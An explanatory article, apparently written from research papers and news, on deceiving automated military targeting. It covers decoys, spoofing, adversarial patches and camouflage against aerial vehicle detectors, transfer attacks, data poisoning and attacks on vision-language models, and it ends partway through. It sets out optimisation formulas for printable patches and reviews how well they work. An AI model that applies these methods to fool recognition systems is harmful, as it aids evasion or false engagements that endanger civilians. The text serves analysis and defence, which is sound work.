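# Deceiving automated targeting: decoys, spoofing, adversarial examples and crisis stability

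## What is automated targeting, and what does it mean to deceive it?

Automated targeting is the use of software to do part of the work between seeing something on a battlefield and shooting at it. Its core is automated target recognition, which is software that finds and classifies possible military targets in sensor data such as drone video, radar returns or satellite images. Armed forces use it because their sensors collect far more data than people can look at. Their opponents try to deceive the software into reporting false targets or missing real ones.

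Deception of this kind is older than computers. In 1917 the Royal Navy began to paint ships in clashing geometric blocks so that German submarine officers would misjudge their course and speed, as Newdick (2026) recounts in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Some Russian army trucks now carry similar patterns, apparently to mislead recognition software used with Ukrainian drone cameras. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deception should now target "the entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision" as well as the enemy commander. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, and has since founded a company that develops decoys. Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is a proposal, and reports seeing only human reactions at first hand.

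### The targeting chain

American doctrine for striking targets that appear at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", as The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* explains, and the Department of Defense (2018) uses the same steps in its manual on joint targeting. Dividing the process into eight stages is more useful for studying deception, because software does some of the work and people do the rest, and a trick that works at one stage may fail at the next.

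The chain starts with *sensing*, when a camera, radar or radio receiver collects data. The difficulty is the volume of data. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It is a current example of a decision-support system, which prepares choices for people. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources.

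*Detection* finds the parts of an image that may contain something of interest, and *classification* labels each one as, for example, a truck, launcher or aircraft. Targeting systems use machine learning mainly at these two stages. In Maven, computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and each one appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. *Tracking* then links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the system follows one moving truck instead of reporting a new one in each frame.

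At *nomination*, a person or program proposes an object as a target and gives its position and the evidence for it. Maven's users check the labels the models assigned, and an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could make the strike. Large language models are now used at this stage too. A former Maven technology chief told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

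The next stage is the *decision* to fire or hold, which the user makes in Maven. *Engagement* is the shot itself, including any guidance by the weapon in flight. *Damage assessment* establishes what the shot hit, usually with the same kinds of sensor used at the start of the chain, which have the same weaknesses. A force that mistakes a burnt-out decoy for a burnt-out launcher will cross the launcher off its list while the real one still works.

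Maven's main benefit has been speed. According to CSIS, it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, though many teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared some of the targets beforehand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". But the published numbers cover output and staffing, and it is hard to see how anyone could infer from them what share of wrong yellow boxes a busy reviewer catches.

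### How much a person decides

Specialists often describe a human as "in the loop" when the system fires only with a person's approval, "on the loop" when it fires unless a person stops it, and "out of the loop" when no person can intervene. US policy makes similar distinctions. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses the target and the weapon engages it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects targets itself, but a person monitors it and can halt it. An autonomous weapon, in the 2012 wording that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".

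The current version of that policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring human approval of every shot. The directive also exempts operator-supervised systems that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack from the special senior review required for other autonomous weapons. These systems have to act in seconds, so a false track would probably get less scrutiny there than anywhere else in the chain.

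The 2012 text already named spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure that could lead to "unintended engagements", and the 2023 text requires weapons with AI to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The vocabulary is less settled than these rules suggest, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Official statements tend to be simpler. In a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US admiral Brad Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot.

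A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to have had no human in the final decision. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) sets out the findings of a New York Times investigation. A Russian Molniya drone, flying in a group of about six, exploded at a petrol station and killed three civilians. Investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have steered it, but they found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, with images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. They believe an operator programmed the destination and the drone then selected its final target, propane tanks, without help. According to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), experts think these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the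 loop.

All this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and the article showed wreckage from other drones in the attack, not from the one that killed. The technical account is still plausible. Meduza notes that until now both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only in the last part of an attack, to hold a target that an operator has already picked.

Navigating by camera is a separate and much older ability. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles carried a device that compared the view below with stored pictures, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons") points out. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently used terrain images to stay on course and a trained model to choose what to hit. An opponent could try to deceive either the navigation or the target selection.

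### Scores, thresholds and errors

Imagine a single frame from a reconnaissance drone. It shows a farm track, a military truck half under some trees, a tractor with a trailer, and a shed. The *recognition model* is the machine-learning model inside the targeting software, which has learned from many labelled pictures what military trucks tend to look like. It gives each object a label and a *confidence score*, here a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that as candidates for "military truck" the truck scores 0.72, the tractor 0.55 and the shed 0.08. (The figures are invented.)

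The *alarm threshold* is the score above which the system reports an object as a target. With the threshold at 0.6, the operator sees one box, around the truck. At 0.5, a second box appears around the tractor. This is a *false positive*, a reported target that is not there. At 0.8, no boxes appear and the truck is a *false negative*, a target that the system fails to report. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A deceiver only needs to push the score across the threshold. Newdick describes the striped Russian trucks similarly, explaining that a vehicle whose appearance is distorted enough may no longer reach the level of certainty at which a drone would attack.

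A score of 0.72 means a 72 per cent chance of a truck only if somebody has compared the model's past scores with the truth under similar conditions and found that they match. That comparison is little help for an object that is *out of distribution*, or unlike the data on which the developers trained the model.

The other problem is that even an accurate model can produce mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose a search area contains 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers, and a model reports 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly reports 1 per cent of the other vehicles. It will flag 45 launchers and about 100 other vehicles, so roughly seven in ten alarms will be false even without any enemy deception.

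False positives and false negatives are errors in a report. They cause harm in the field only when a person or machine acts on them by firing or holding fire. A *false engagement* is a shot at something that is not the intended kind of target, such as a decoy, a civilian or a friendly unit. In 1983 the Soviet warning system Oko reported an incoming American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The report was a false positive, and no engagement followed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells the case, which involved neither machine learning nor deception, to show how valuable a sceptical human can be. The article warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make a future Petrov less ready to doubt such a report.

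A *missed threat* is a real attack or weapon that the defender does not recognise in time to act. A single false negative may not cause one, because another sensor can detect what the first one missed. A threat can also be missed without a false negative, when the software raises a correct alarm but an operator dismisses it after dealing with decoys all night.

The deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit neither category. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone was heading for the kind of object it could recognise, failed to get round a building near a petrol station, and blew up before reaching the station's tanks. Its recognition may have worked perfectly, but the tanks were still not a proper target, because the station was civilian.

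### What each kind of deception alters

A *decoy* is a physical object built so that the enemy will mistake it for a military target. Russia sends cheap unarmed drones, made of foam or wood, alongside the Shahed attack drones it launches at Ukraine. They carry a lens that returns a strong radar echo, and on radar they look enough like the armed model for defenders to treat them as a threat. Maurin puts their price below $10,000, compared with several hundred thousand to several million dollars for a Western interceptor missile. Decoys fool people as readily as machines, because a person at the radar display works from the same echo as the software.

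*Spoofing* means sending or reflecting false signals so that a receiver or radar reports a wrong position, identity or track. The lens on a decoy drone does some of this too, so the categories overlap slightly. Spoofing fools people through the instruments they rely on. A navigator who trusts a satellite receiver will believe the false position it displays, and only an independent source, such as a look at the coastline, will reveal the error. False signals can also reach people directly. In January 2025 Maurin made a fake radio call for help, pretending to be in a trench when it was unclear which side held it. Within two minutes a drone overhead showed two Russian soldiers coming out of a bunker there, with what looked like a prisoner, to search the trench.

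An *adversarial example* is an input computed to make a machine-learning model err, by searching for the changes that shift the model's score the most. For a recognition model, these changes alter the edges, textures and shapes it uses to choose a label. An *adversarial patch* confines the changes to a printable area on or near an object. If the object is a truck, the camera still records it accurately, so a person looking at the same picture will usually see a truck with something odd on it.

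Much of what armies have tried in the field is cruder than that. Since 2023 Russia has laid old tyres over the wings of parked bombers, and in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft under them. The tyres make the aircraft look unlike the model's training pictures without a computed pattern, and any person can still see what it is. The striped trucks go further, since they stand out to the human eye far more than plain green ones. It is not known how well the stripes work. Newdick adds that a drone's developers could train it to look for them, and that the paint may not affect infrared sensors at all.

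Human checks are more useful against some deceptions than others. A person looking at the image will probably notice a painted truck or a printed patch, but may only add delay when faced with a good decoy or a false radar track, unless they can consult a different kind of sensor. *Sensor fusion* is meant to provide that second view automatically by combining evidence from several kinds of sensor before deciding what an object is.

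### Why an error matters more before a war

A *crisis* here is a confrontation in which governments see a serious danger of war and have little time to decide, but have not yet begun to fight. *Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or fears that the other will. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* explains that, under this condition, two sides that wish to avoid war feel no pressure to launch a pre-emptive strike, and a war should start only if somebody means to start it. Conflict can still widen through *inadvertent escalation*, in which people take actions that escalate it without expecting them to.

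During a war, most targeting errors are expensive and some are terrible, but the two sides are already fighting, so they rarely learn anything new about each other's intentions from a single mistaken shot. An air-defence crew in Ukraine that fires at a foam drone has lost an interceptor. During a standoff, however, a crew that misidentifies a patrol aircraft may fire the first shot, and the other government then has to work out, perhaps within hours, whether it was deliberate.

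## How can a pattern make a recognition model miss a vehicle or see a false one?

The truck in the earlier example scored 0.72 in a drone's picture, above the alarm threshold of 0.6. To hide it, an opponent needs to change the picture in a way that lowers the score by slightly more than 0.12. The opponent might find such a change by trial and error. But a recognition model is a long chain of arithmetic, so anyone with a copy can calculate how the score depends on every pixel.

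### Why computed inputs fool models

A recognition model learns to identify trucks from labelled pictures, as a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until it labels them correctly. The model can learn to use any statistical cue that helps. Wheels and a cab are useful cues, but so may be a faint texture that happens to appear with trucks in the training pictures and that no person would notice. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues called these fainter cues "non-robust features". Such features predict the label well in ordinary pictures, but a small, well-chosen change to the picture breaks their correlation with the label.

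Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this account on a tiny network that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. After training that included adversarial examples, the network had dropped exactly the 70 features that Elimadi had set up as non-robust. That fits the account, but Elimadi had also made those features thirty times fainter than the rest, and the network only had to reproduce lists of numbers. The features of real pictures are unlikely to divide so cleanly into robust and non-robust.

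A second explanation, the "superposition" in Elimadi's title, concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and changing one also changes others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that the overlap does little harm on natural inputs, where few concepts are active at once. A computed input can activate combinations that never occur in nature. In networks simple enough for the researchers to derive the best attack mathematically, a standard search found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction. They consider superposition a sufficient but not necessary cause of the weakness, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) likewise concludes that it is at least one cause.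 The two explanations are compatible, since a model can use faint cues and also store overlapping concepts.

The basic formula is short. If x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, then an adversarial example is

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

such that the model gives x′ a wrong label although a person would still label it correctly. Here δ is the list of changes, the bars measure its size, and ε is the budget, meaning the largest change the attacker allows. A small budget keeps the new picture looking like the old one.

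To find δ, the attacker uses the *gradient*, a list of how fast the score would rise or fall as each pixel gets brighter. A program moves every pixel a small step in the direction that lowers the score, trims any change that exceeds the budget, recalculates the gradient and repeats. Stevinson and colleagues ran 50 such steps. Each pixel has little effect alone, but if the truck covers 10,000 pixels and each change lowers the score by 0.00002, together they lower it by 0.2, from 0.72 to 0.52, and the yellow box disappears. With the sign reversed, the same program could raise the tractor's score from 0.55 to above the threshold.

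### From altered pixels to a printed patch

All this assumes an attacker who can edit the image file. An army hiding a truck can seldom do that, but it can change the truck's appearance. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, stress how different the two tasks are, because a printed pattern must still work after the printer, the light and the camera have altered it. An adversarial patch compensates by dropping the tight limit on how much the image may change, so the attacker can make its colours as conspicuous as they like.

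Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, set out a compact version of the calculation for hiding cars from a detector that looks down from above. For each training image i, a program adjusts the patch P to make this quantity as small as possible (with the two weights renamed a and b):

Lᵢ(P) = max(Sᵢ) + a · NPS(P) + b · TV(P)

Sᵢ stands for the *objectness scores* in the image after the patch is added. An objectness score is the model's confidence that a candidate box contains any object. The formula uses the highest score because the model detects the car if even one box scores above the threshold.

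NPS, the *non-printability score*, grows when the patch contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. TV, or *total variation*, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it grows with speckle and pushes the program towards larger, smoother shapes. The weights (0.01 and 2.5 in Woo and Lee's experiments) determine how much attack strength is sacrificed for a printable pattern that a distant camera can resolve. In simulation, smoothness helped up to a point. Patches computed with no TV term cut objectness by about a third, and those with a moderate one by about four fifths, but a very heavy one turned the patch into nearly a single colour and cut objectness by less than half.

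Limiting a patch to printable colours does not always make it less effective. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure what their printer could reproduce. Patches limited to the measured colours were more effective than patches made from an idealised set against some models and less effective against others.

The patch can also be placed off the vehicle. Woo and Lee tried a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof and long strips on the ground around the car. The strips can work because a detector learns from a car's surroundings as well as from the car. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, built a patch that could suppress almost every detection in a picture, including those of objects far from the patch.

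### Why a physical pattern needs many views

A pattern computed for one picture tends to fail in the next. When Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, first tried to hide a stop sign, their patterns stopped working as soon as the sign moved to another part of the image. The usual remedy is *expectation over transformation*, which means computing the pattern against the average of many random views. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write it as a search for the patch p that minimises

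E [ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ], averaged over random scenes x and random transformations t.

The formula is read from the inside out. The program inserts the patch into a random scene, transforms it, for instance by turning or shrinking it, and runs the model f on the result. The loss L measures how far the output is from y′, the output the attacker wants, and E is the average over many random scenes and transformations. Braunegg and colleagues, at the American research organisation MITRE, used every angle of rotation and sizes from 5 to 50 per cent of the image. A pattern for a truck has to work across a similar range of angles and sizes, because the people using it don't know where a drone will fly.

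Averaging over many views has limits because a change that helps from one angle may cancel a change that helps from another, as Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) show in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. They add that flat patches work only from certain viewpoints, which is why much recent work covers the whole vehicle. A good average can also hide bad cases. If a pattern conceals a truck from 90 of 100 angles, a drone that circles the truck will still pass through the other ten. The program in *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the views in which the pattern fails and works on those.

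The benefit of training patches on simulated weather is less clear. Woo and Lee conclude that adding simulated rain, fog and snow weakened their patches, because the patches then reduced objectness scores less. But in the same experiments, the weather-trained patches reduced the detector's overall accuracy more than the others did, so whether weather training helps depends on the measure.

Distance also limits these patterns, and averaging cannot correct for it. In Shrestha and colleagues' set-up, one image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels across and any finer detail is blurred. This may partly explain why printed patches failed entirely in desert scenes in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022). Eykholt and colleagues suggested that under such conditions an attacker would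 have to alter large features, such as the object's outline. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) applies that idea in simulation by modifying the whole vehicle, which starts to resemble ordinary camouflage and decoy building.

### Hiding a vehicle and inventing one

Eykholt and colleagues call hiding an object from a model a *disappearance attack*, and making the model report an object that isn't there a *creation attack*. To hide a stop sign, their program lowers the highest probability the model gives a stop sign in any box. To make the model report a false one, the program first has to raise the model's confidence that some box contains an object, and only then the probability that this object is a stop sign.

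Researchers have studied hiding real objects far more than creating false ones. Eykholt and colleagues say they spent considerably less time on creation and call those results preliminary. The more recent work on vehicles by Woo and Lee, Shrestha and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Lou and colleagues all aims to suppress detections. Braunegg and colleagues, by contrast, printed 60 patches meant to make detectors report non-military objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers photographed the patches in public places.

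The imbalance probably reflects civilian worries about cars that miss stop signs. Armies may also see little need for creation attacks, since an ordinary decoy already creates a false target and fools people too. But creation attacks lead more directly to shooting at the wrong thing than hiding a launcher does, because a pattern that the model labels as a launcher gives the other side something to fire at, whereas a hidden launcher can become a missed threat. If the pattern is on a civilian lorry or a roof, the result is a false engagement. A human checker would probably catch this, but only by looking at the image itself and not just at a list of labels and coordinates.

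A single pattern can both create a false object and hide real ones. *DPatch* (2018) describes a patch that makes a detector report the patch itself and ignore the real objects in the image. Hiding an object can also lead to a wrong shot, for example if the detector misses an ambulance parked beside the target.

### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs access to the model itself, called *white-box* access, to calculate a gradient exactly. Woo and Lee assume this access and acknowledge that doing so gives an upper bound on the detector's vulnerability. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows nothing about the inside of the model. *Grey-box* access falls between the two, but authors define it differently. In *ARMOR* (2026), which is about detecting cars from the air, a grey-box attacker does not know what defences the other side has added. Other authors use the term for an attacker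 who has a related model but no access to the target model.

An army would usually start near the black-box end, knowing little about the enemy's model. It may learn more by recovering weapons that carry their own recognition software and were shot down or failed to explode. Given time, an engineer might extract a working copy of the model from a computer like the one recovered in Zaporizhzhia.

An attacker without a copy of the target model computes the pattern on a substitute and relies on *transfer*, which occurs when an attack also works under conditions it was not computed for. Transfer is surprising because models with different designs have quite different internal numbers. The likely reason it works is that models trained on similar data pick up similar cues and store them with similar overlaps, so the same pattern affects both. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by varying how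 similar the internal arrangements of their small networks were. As the arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5 per cent to 98 per cent.

Attackers can improve their chances by optimising one pattern against several models at once, so that it relies less on the quirks of any single model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised on two detectors also degraded detection with models and datasets not used in the optimisation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports the same for patterns that cover a vehicle. Transfer is still inconsistent. When Braunegg and colleagues tested digitally inserted patches on models other than the one each was made for, some pairings failed almost completely and others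 came close to white-box performance.

These experiments mostly use public detectors, many of which learned from the same public photographs. A military model trained on secret drone footage would have less in common with an attacker's substitute, so a pattern designed on the substitute ought to transfer less well. It would transfer better if the developers had adapted a public model, as Woo and Lee did when they retrained a detector, first trained on everyday photographs, on overhead views of cars. Outsiders can rarely tell which military models were adapted from public ones.

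### Computed patterns and merely unfamiliar paint

The striped Russian trucks and the tyres on parked bombers may work simply because they make the vehicle look unlike the images the model was trained on. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model for this, but cannot control the result. The score of a truck in odd paint may fall, stay the same or even rise, or the model may choose a different label. Braunegg and colleagues found that detectors often labelled square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts, which had more to do with the patches' shape than with their computer-optimised pattern.

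To show that a patch's computed pattern matters, an experiment needs to compare it with something equally strange that nobody optimised, because any object stuck on a car may lower the model's score. Shrestha and colleagues compared each decal with a control of the same size and found that most of the raw success against object detectors came from having any object stuck on the vehicle.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, compares random and optimised versions of an angular, splinter-like camouflage pattern. The colours are fixed, and the program can only move the points that determine where the splinters lie. On computer-generated people dressed in one night-time colour scheme, the detector's average precision (a summary of its accuracy, where 1 is perfect) was 0.70 with random splinters and 0.26 with optimised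 ones. Both would pass for camouflage to a casual observer. Optimising the pattern clearly mattered, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers put other colours into the same shapes. Nobody has yet printed the patterns on cloth, which fades and folds.

The difference also affects what a defender can do. Developers can make striped paint familiar to a model by training it on striped trucks. They can also train it on a known computed pattern, but an opponent who obtains the retrained model can compute a new one.

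### Radar and infrared images

Printed patterns work against photographs because a camera records reflected light and ink changes which colours a surface reflects. Imaging radar sends out radio waves, typically centimetres long, and records their echoes. A thin layer of ordinary ink hardly affects these waves. The echo depends on the surface's shape, angle and material, and metal corners give especially bright returns. To alter a radar image, a deceiver therefore has to add reflectors, cover surfaces with absorbing material or transmit false echoes. The lens in Russia's decoy drones is a simple radar reflector.

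An attacker with access to the image file could still change the pixels of a radar image, but many such changes would match no arrangement of objects on the ground. In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) mention a method by Peng and colleagues that uses a model of how targets scatter radar waves to guide the changes, which should keep them closer to what physical objects could produce. Much less work of this sort has been published on radar images than on photographs.

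Thermal infrared cameras record the radiation that objects emit rather than their colour, so a pattern needs materials that are warmer or cooler than their surroundings or that insulate differently. Researchers have tried heated and cooled blocks, and clothing made with aerogel, a very light insulator. To deceive a drone with both a colour and an infrared camera, a truck would need a pattern that works in both.

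### Models that describe whole scenes

Since 2025, researchers have begun to attack *vision-language models* that analyse overhead imagery. These models take an image and answer in words. Language models are already used at the target nomination stage, so a false description could affect every later step.

Fu and colleagues try to make such a model describe a scene the attacker chooses. They start with two aerial pictures of different kinds of land. Their program alters the first picture until five public image encoders, used as substitutes for the target model, represent it similarly to the second. No pixel changes by more than about 6 per cent of the brightness range. They then show the altered picture to models the program did not use. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model since overtaken by newer ones, gave a description that matched the false scene in 50 per cent of cases in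 one set of pictures and 71 per cent in another. The best earlier method reached 30 and 39 per cent. The test was lenient, since a description counted as a match if another language model gave it a similarity score above 0.5.

Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AirflowAttack*, use a similar method on infrared images, adding the same pattern, made to look like turbulent warm air, to every image. They computed the pattern on only one of five models, but it changed the label in an average of 48.5 per cent of cases across all five. Some vision-language models also became more confident and described the pattern as real evidence of temperature differences. An analyst who takes a confident explanation as a reason not to check could miss the error.

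The result is weaker than it first appears because the pattern could change a pixel by up to 39 per cent of the brightness range, and plain stripe noise of the same strength changed 37 per cent of the labels. The researchers also assembled their infrared images by removing pictures whose file names or metadata pointed to colour photography, so some of the remaining images may not be thermal.

Both attacks alter the image after the sensor has recorded it. An opponent would need access to the data link or the image archive, and with that access could do many other things, such as replace the image altogether. No one has shown that a painted surface or a warm object on the ground can make these models produce a chosen description of an overhead scene.

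### Corrupted training data

An attacker can also mislead a model by slipping misleading examples into its training data, which is called *data poisoning*. The model then makes errors on inputs that nobody has altered. Strom (2021), in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps, treats poisoning and adversarial examples as the two main ways to deceive military AI. The thesis compares them using simple models and simulated data, so its results provide little evidence about imagery from a real battlefield.

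An opponent can poison a recognition model's training data without breaking into a computer, because armies train these models on pictures of the enemy's equipment and the enemy chooses what to leave in view. If analysts label a hundred inflatable launchers as real, the model learns to recognize launchers by the features of inflatables, such as creases, and may give decoys higher scores than real launchers. Mistaken damage assessments make this worse, because a decoy recorded as a confirmed kill appears to have a trustworthy label. Once analysts discover the mistake, they can relabel the pictures and train the model to tell decoys from launchers, but this gives the opponent a reason to make its real launchers look inflatable.

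## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Judging an attack on a recognition model requires knowing how often the model errs when nobody is interfering. Armed forces publish little about this, so most accuracy scores come from research models and public image datasets.

The most impressive score for military vehicles comes from MSTAR, a 1995 set of radar images of ten vehicle types from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Academic models label more than 99 per cent of these images correctly, according to Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American think tank RAND in 2022. But each image shows a single vehicle, cropped and centred, so the model only has to name it. Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector on a version that places the same vehicles in wider radar scenes,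 where the software has to find them first. The detector scored 57 per cent on *mean average precision*, a measure that falls both when a detector misses objects and when it reports objects that are not there. The score therefore does not mean that it found 57 per cent of the vehicles.

Scores on overhead photographs vary even more. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a companion paper by members of the same RAND team, reports 71 per cent for a detector that only had to find one type of vehicle, the American Humvee, in drone pictures. A detector that sorted cars into four groups in aerial photographs scored 45 per cent, and one that had to distinguish 60 kinds of object in satellite images scored 5 per cent. The winner of a public competition on those satellite images scored 28 per cent. Woo and Lee's car detector scored 56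 per cent on clear pictures and 34 per cent once they had added simulated rain, fog and similar effects. This two-fifths drop occurred without any attempt to deceive the detector.

### How much secrecy protects a model

Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowing a model helps an attacker. They trained a simple model to sort small photographs into ten everyday categories, such as cats and ships, and it labelled 73 per cent of them correctly before they altered the pixels with a basic gradient attack. An attacker with a full copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. One who knew only the model's design cut it to 15 per cent, and one who knew only the training pictures cut it to 16 per cent. Even an attacker who knew neither cut it to 18 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing.

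Keeping everything secret gained the defender only ten percentage points in this test. Secrecy does make more work for the attacker, because someone without the training pictures has to collect and label their own. Blurring the attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor weakened the attack slightly, raising the model's accuracy from 18 to 20 per cent. The numbers are unlikely to be the same for a truck seen from a drone, since the test used tiny photographs and the attacker could edit the files directly. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on its own models.

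### A Jeep in the desert and three cars in town

The RAND team also printed patches and tested them with a Jeep at a desert property in California. A drone filmed the Jeep in 22 sequences from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres), with patches on the vehicle or on the ground along its route. The largest patches were about 1.2 metres square. The team had full copies of the detectors.

Zhang and colleagues first pasted the patches into image files. The larger version cut the car detector's mean average precision from 45 per cent to zero and the Humvee detector's from 71 to 2 per cent. They describe this as reducing detection rates to nearly zero, which is misleading for the Humvee detector. According to the companion paper, its average recall, which measures how many of the real objects it finds, fell only from 77 to 73 per cent. The detector still found most of the Humvees, but the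 patch made it draw many false boxes as well. An operator would have to sort through a cluttered screen rather than face an empty one.

The patches had far less effect on the real Jeep. Zhang and colleagues found that they could disturb the detectors at low altitude, for example by making them report two objects where there was one Jeep. Above roughly 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the patterns and the effect stopped. The companion paper calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective" and reports no frame in which a patch worked as intended, by drawing false detections to itself and suppressing those nearby. The two accounts probably differ in what they count as an effect, since a detector that reports one Jeep as two has been disturbed but has still detected the Jeep.

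The experiment was also a weak test of what a skilled attacker could do. The smaller patch for the satellite detector was 160 pixels wide, which represented 48 metres on the ground at 30 centimetres per pixel. The team printed its patches 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that width. Even in an image file, resizing the patch or the picture to 89.5 per cent cancelled the effect. The team averaged over random sizes for only one patch, without noticeable benefit. The team acknowledges these limits and does not claim that every physical attack would fail.

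An earlier experiment on real cars had succeeded. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) averaged their patches over random sizes, rotations and brightness levels. They laid a printed sheet on the roofs of three cars, or strips on the ground around them, and filmed from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average objectness scores fell by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the patch's position. In one pair of images, a car's score fell from 0.914 to 0.288, below the alarm threshold of 0.5.

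The test conditions strongly favoured these attackers. They had a full copy of the detector, and they computed each patch on hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park where they later tested it, taken from the same height. An army could prepare this way for an airfield that it knows a satellite will pass over, but it could hardly do so for a moving truck.

### Two measures and two best placements

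Woo and Lee's 2026 paper and the earlier one by Du and colleagues together report only one successful physical experiment on real cars. Woo and Lee's paper adds new digital tests, but its physical results match the earlier ones down to the number of video frames, and its table cites the earlier paper.

Woo and Lee use a different measure for each kind of test. In the digital one they can compare the same picture with and without the patch, so they calculate the *average objectness reduction rate*:

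AORR = average of (s − s′) / s

Here s is a car's score in the original picture and s′ its score after they insert the patch. Real video offers no such pairs, because the light, the camera and sometimes the car have moved between one recording and the next. For the physical test they therefore use the *objectness score ratio*:

OSR = (average score in frames with the patch) / (average score in frames without it)

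A high reduction rate and a low ratio both indicate a strong attack, but whether the car disappears from the operator's screen depends on the detection threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the car scores 0.9 before the attack, a ratio of 0.75 lowers the score to about 0.68 and the system still reports the car, while a ratio of 0.25 lowers it to about 0.23 and the system no longer does.

In the digital test, the strips around the car worked best, reducing objectness by 86 per cent, against 73 per cent for the sheet on the roof. On two real cars standing in the sun, the roof sheet worked better, with ratios of 0.25 and 0.29, against 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips need exact positioning. A computer places them perfectly, but real strips may lie slightly askew or partly out of view. The roof sheet moves with the car and stays visible from above.

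This is plausible, but it is based on only two cars in one street. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report strong physical results with patterns that leave the target uncovered, and say that these patterns transfer well between detectors. Placing a patch around the target may therefore work better than Woo and Lee's comparison suggests.

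### What any poster would have done

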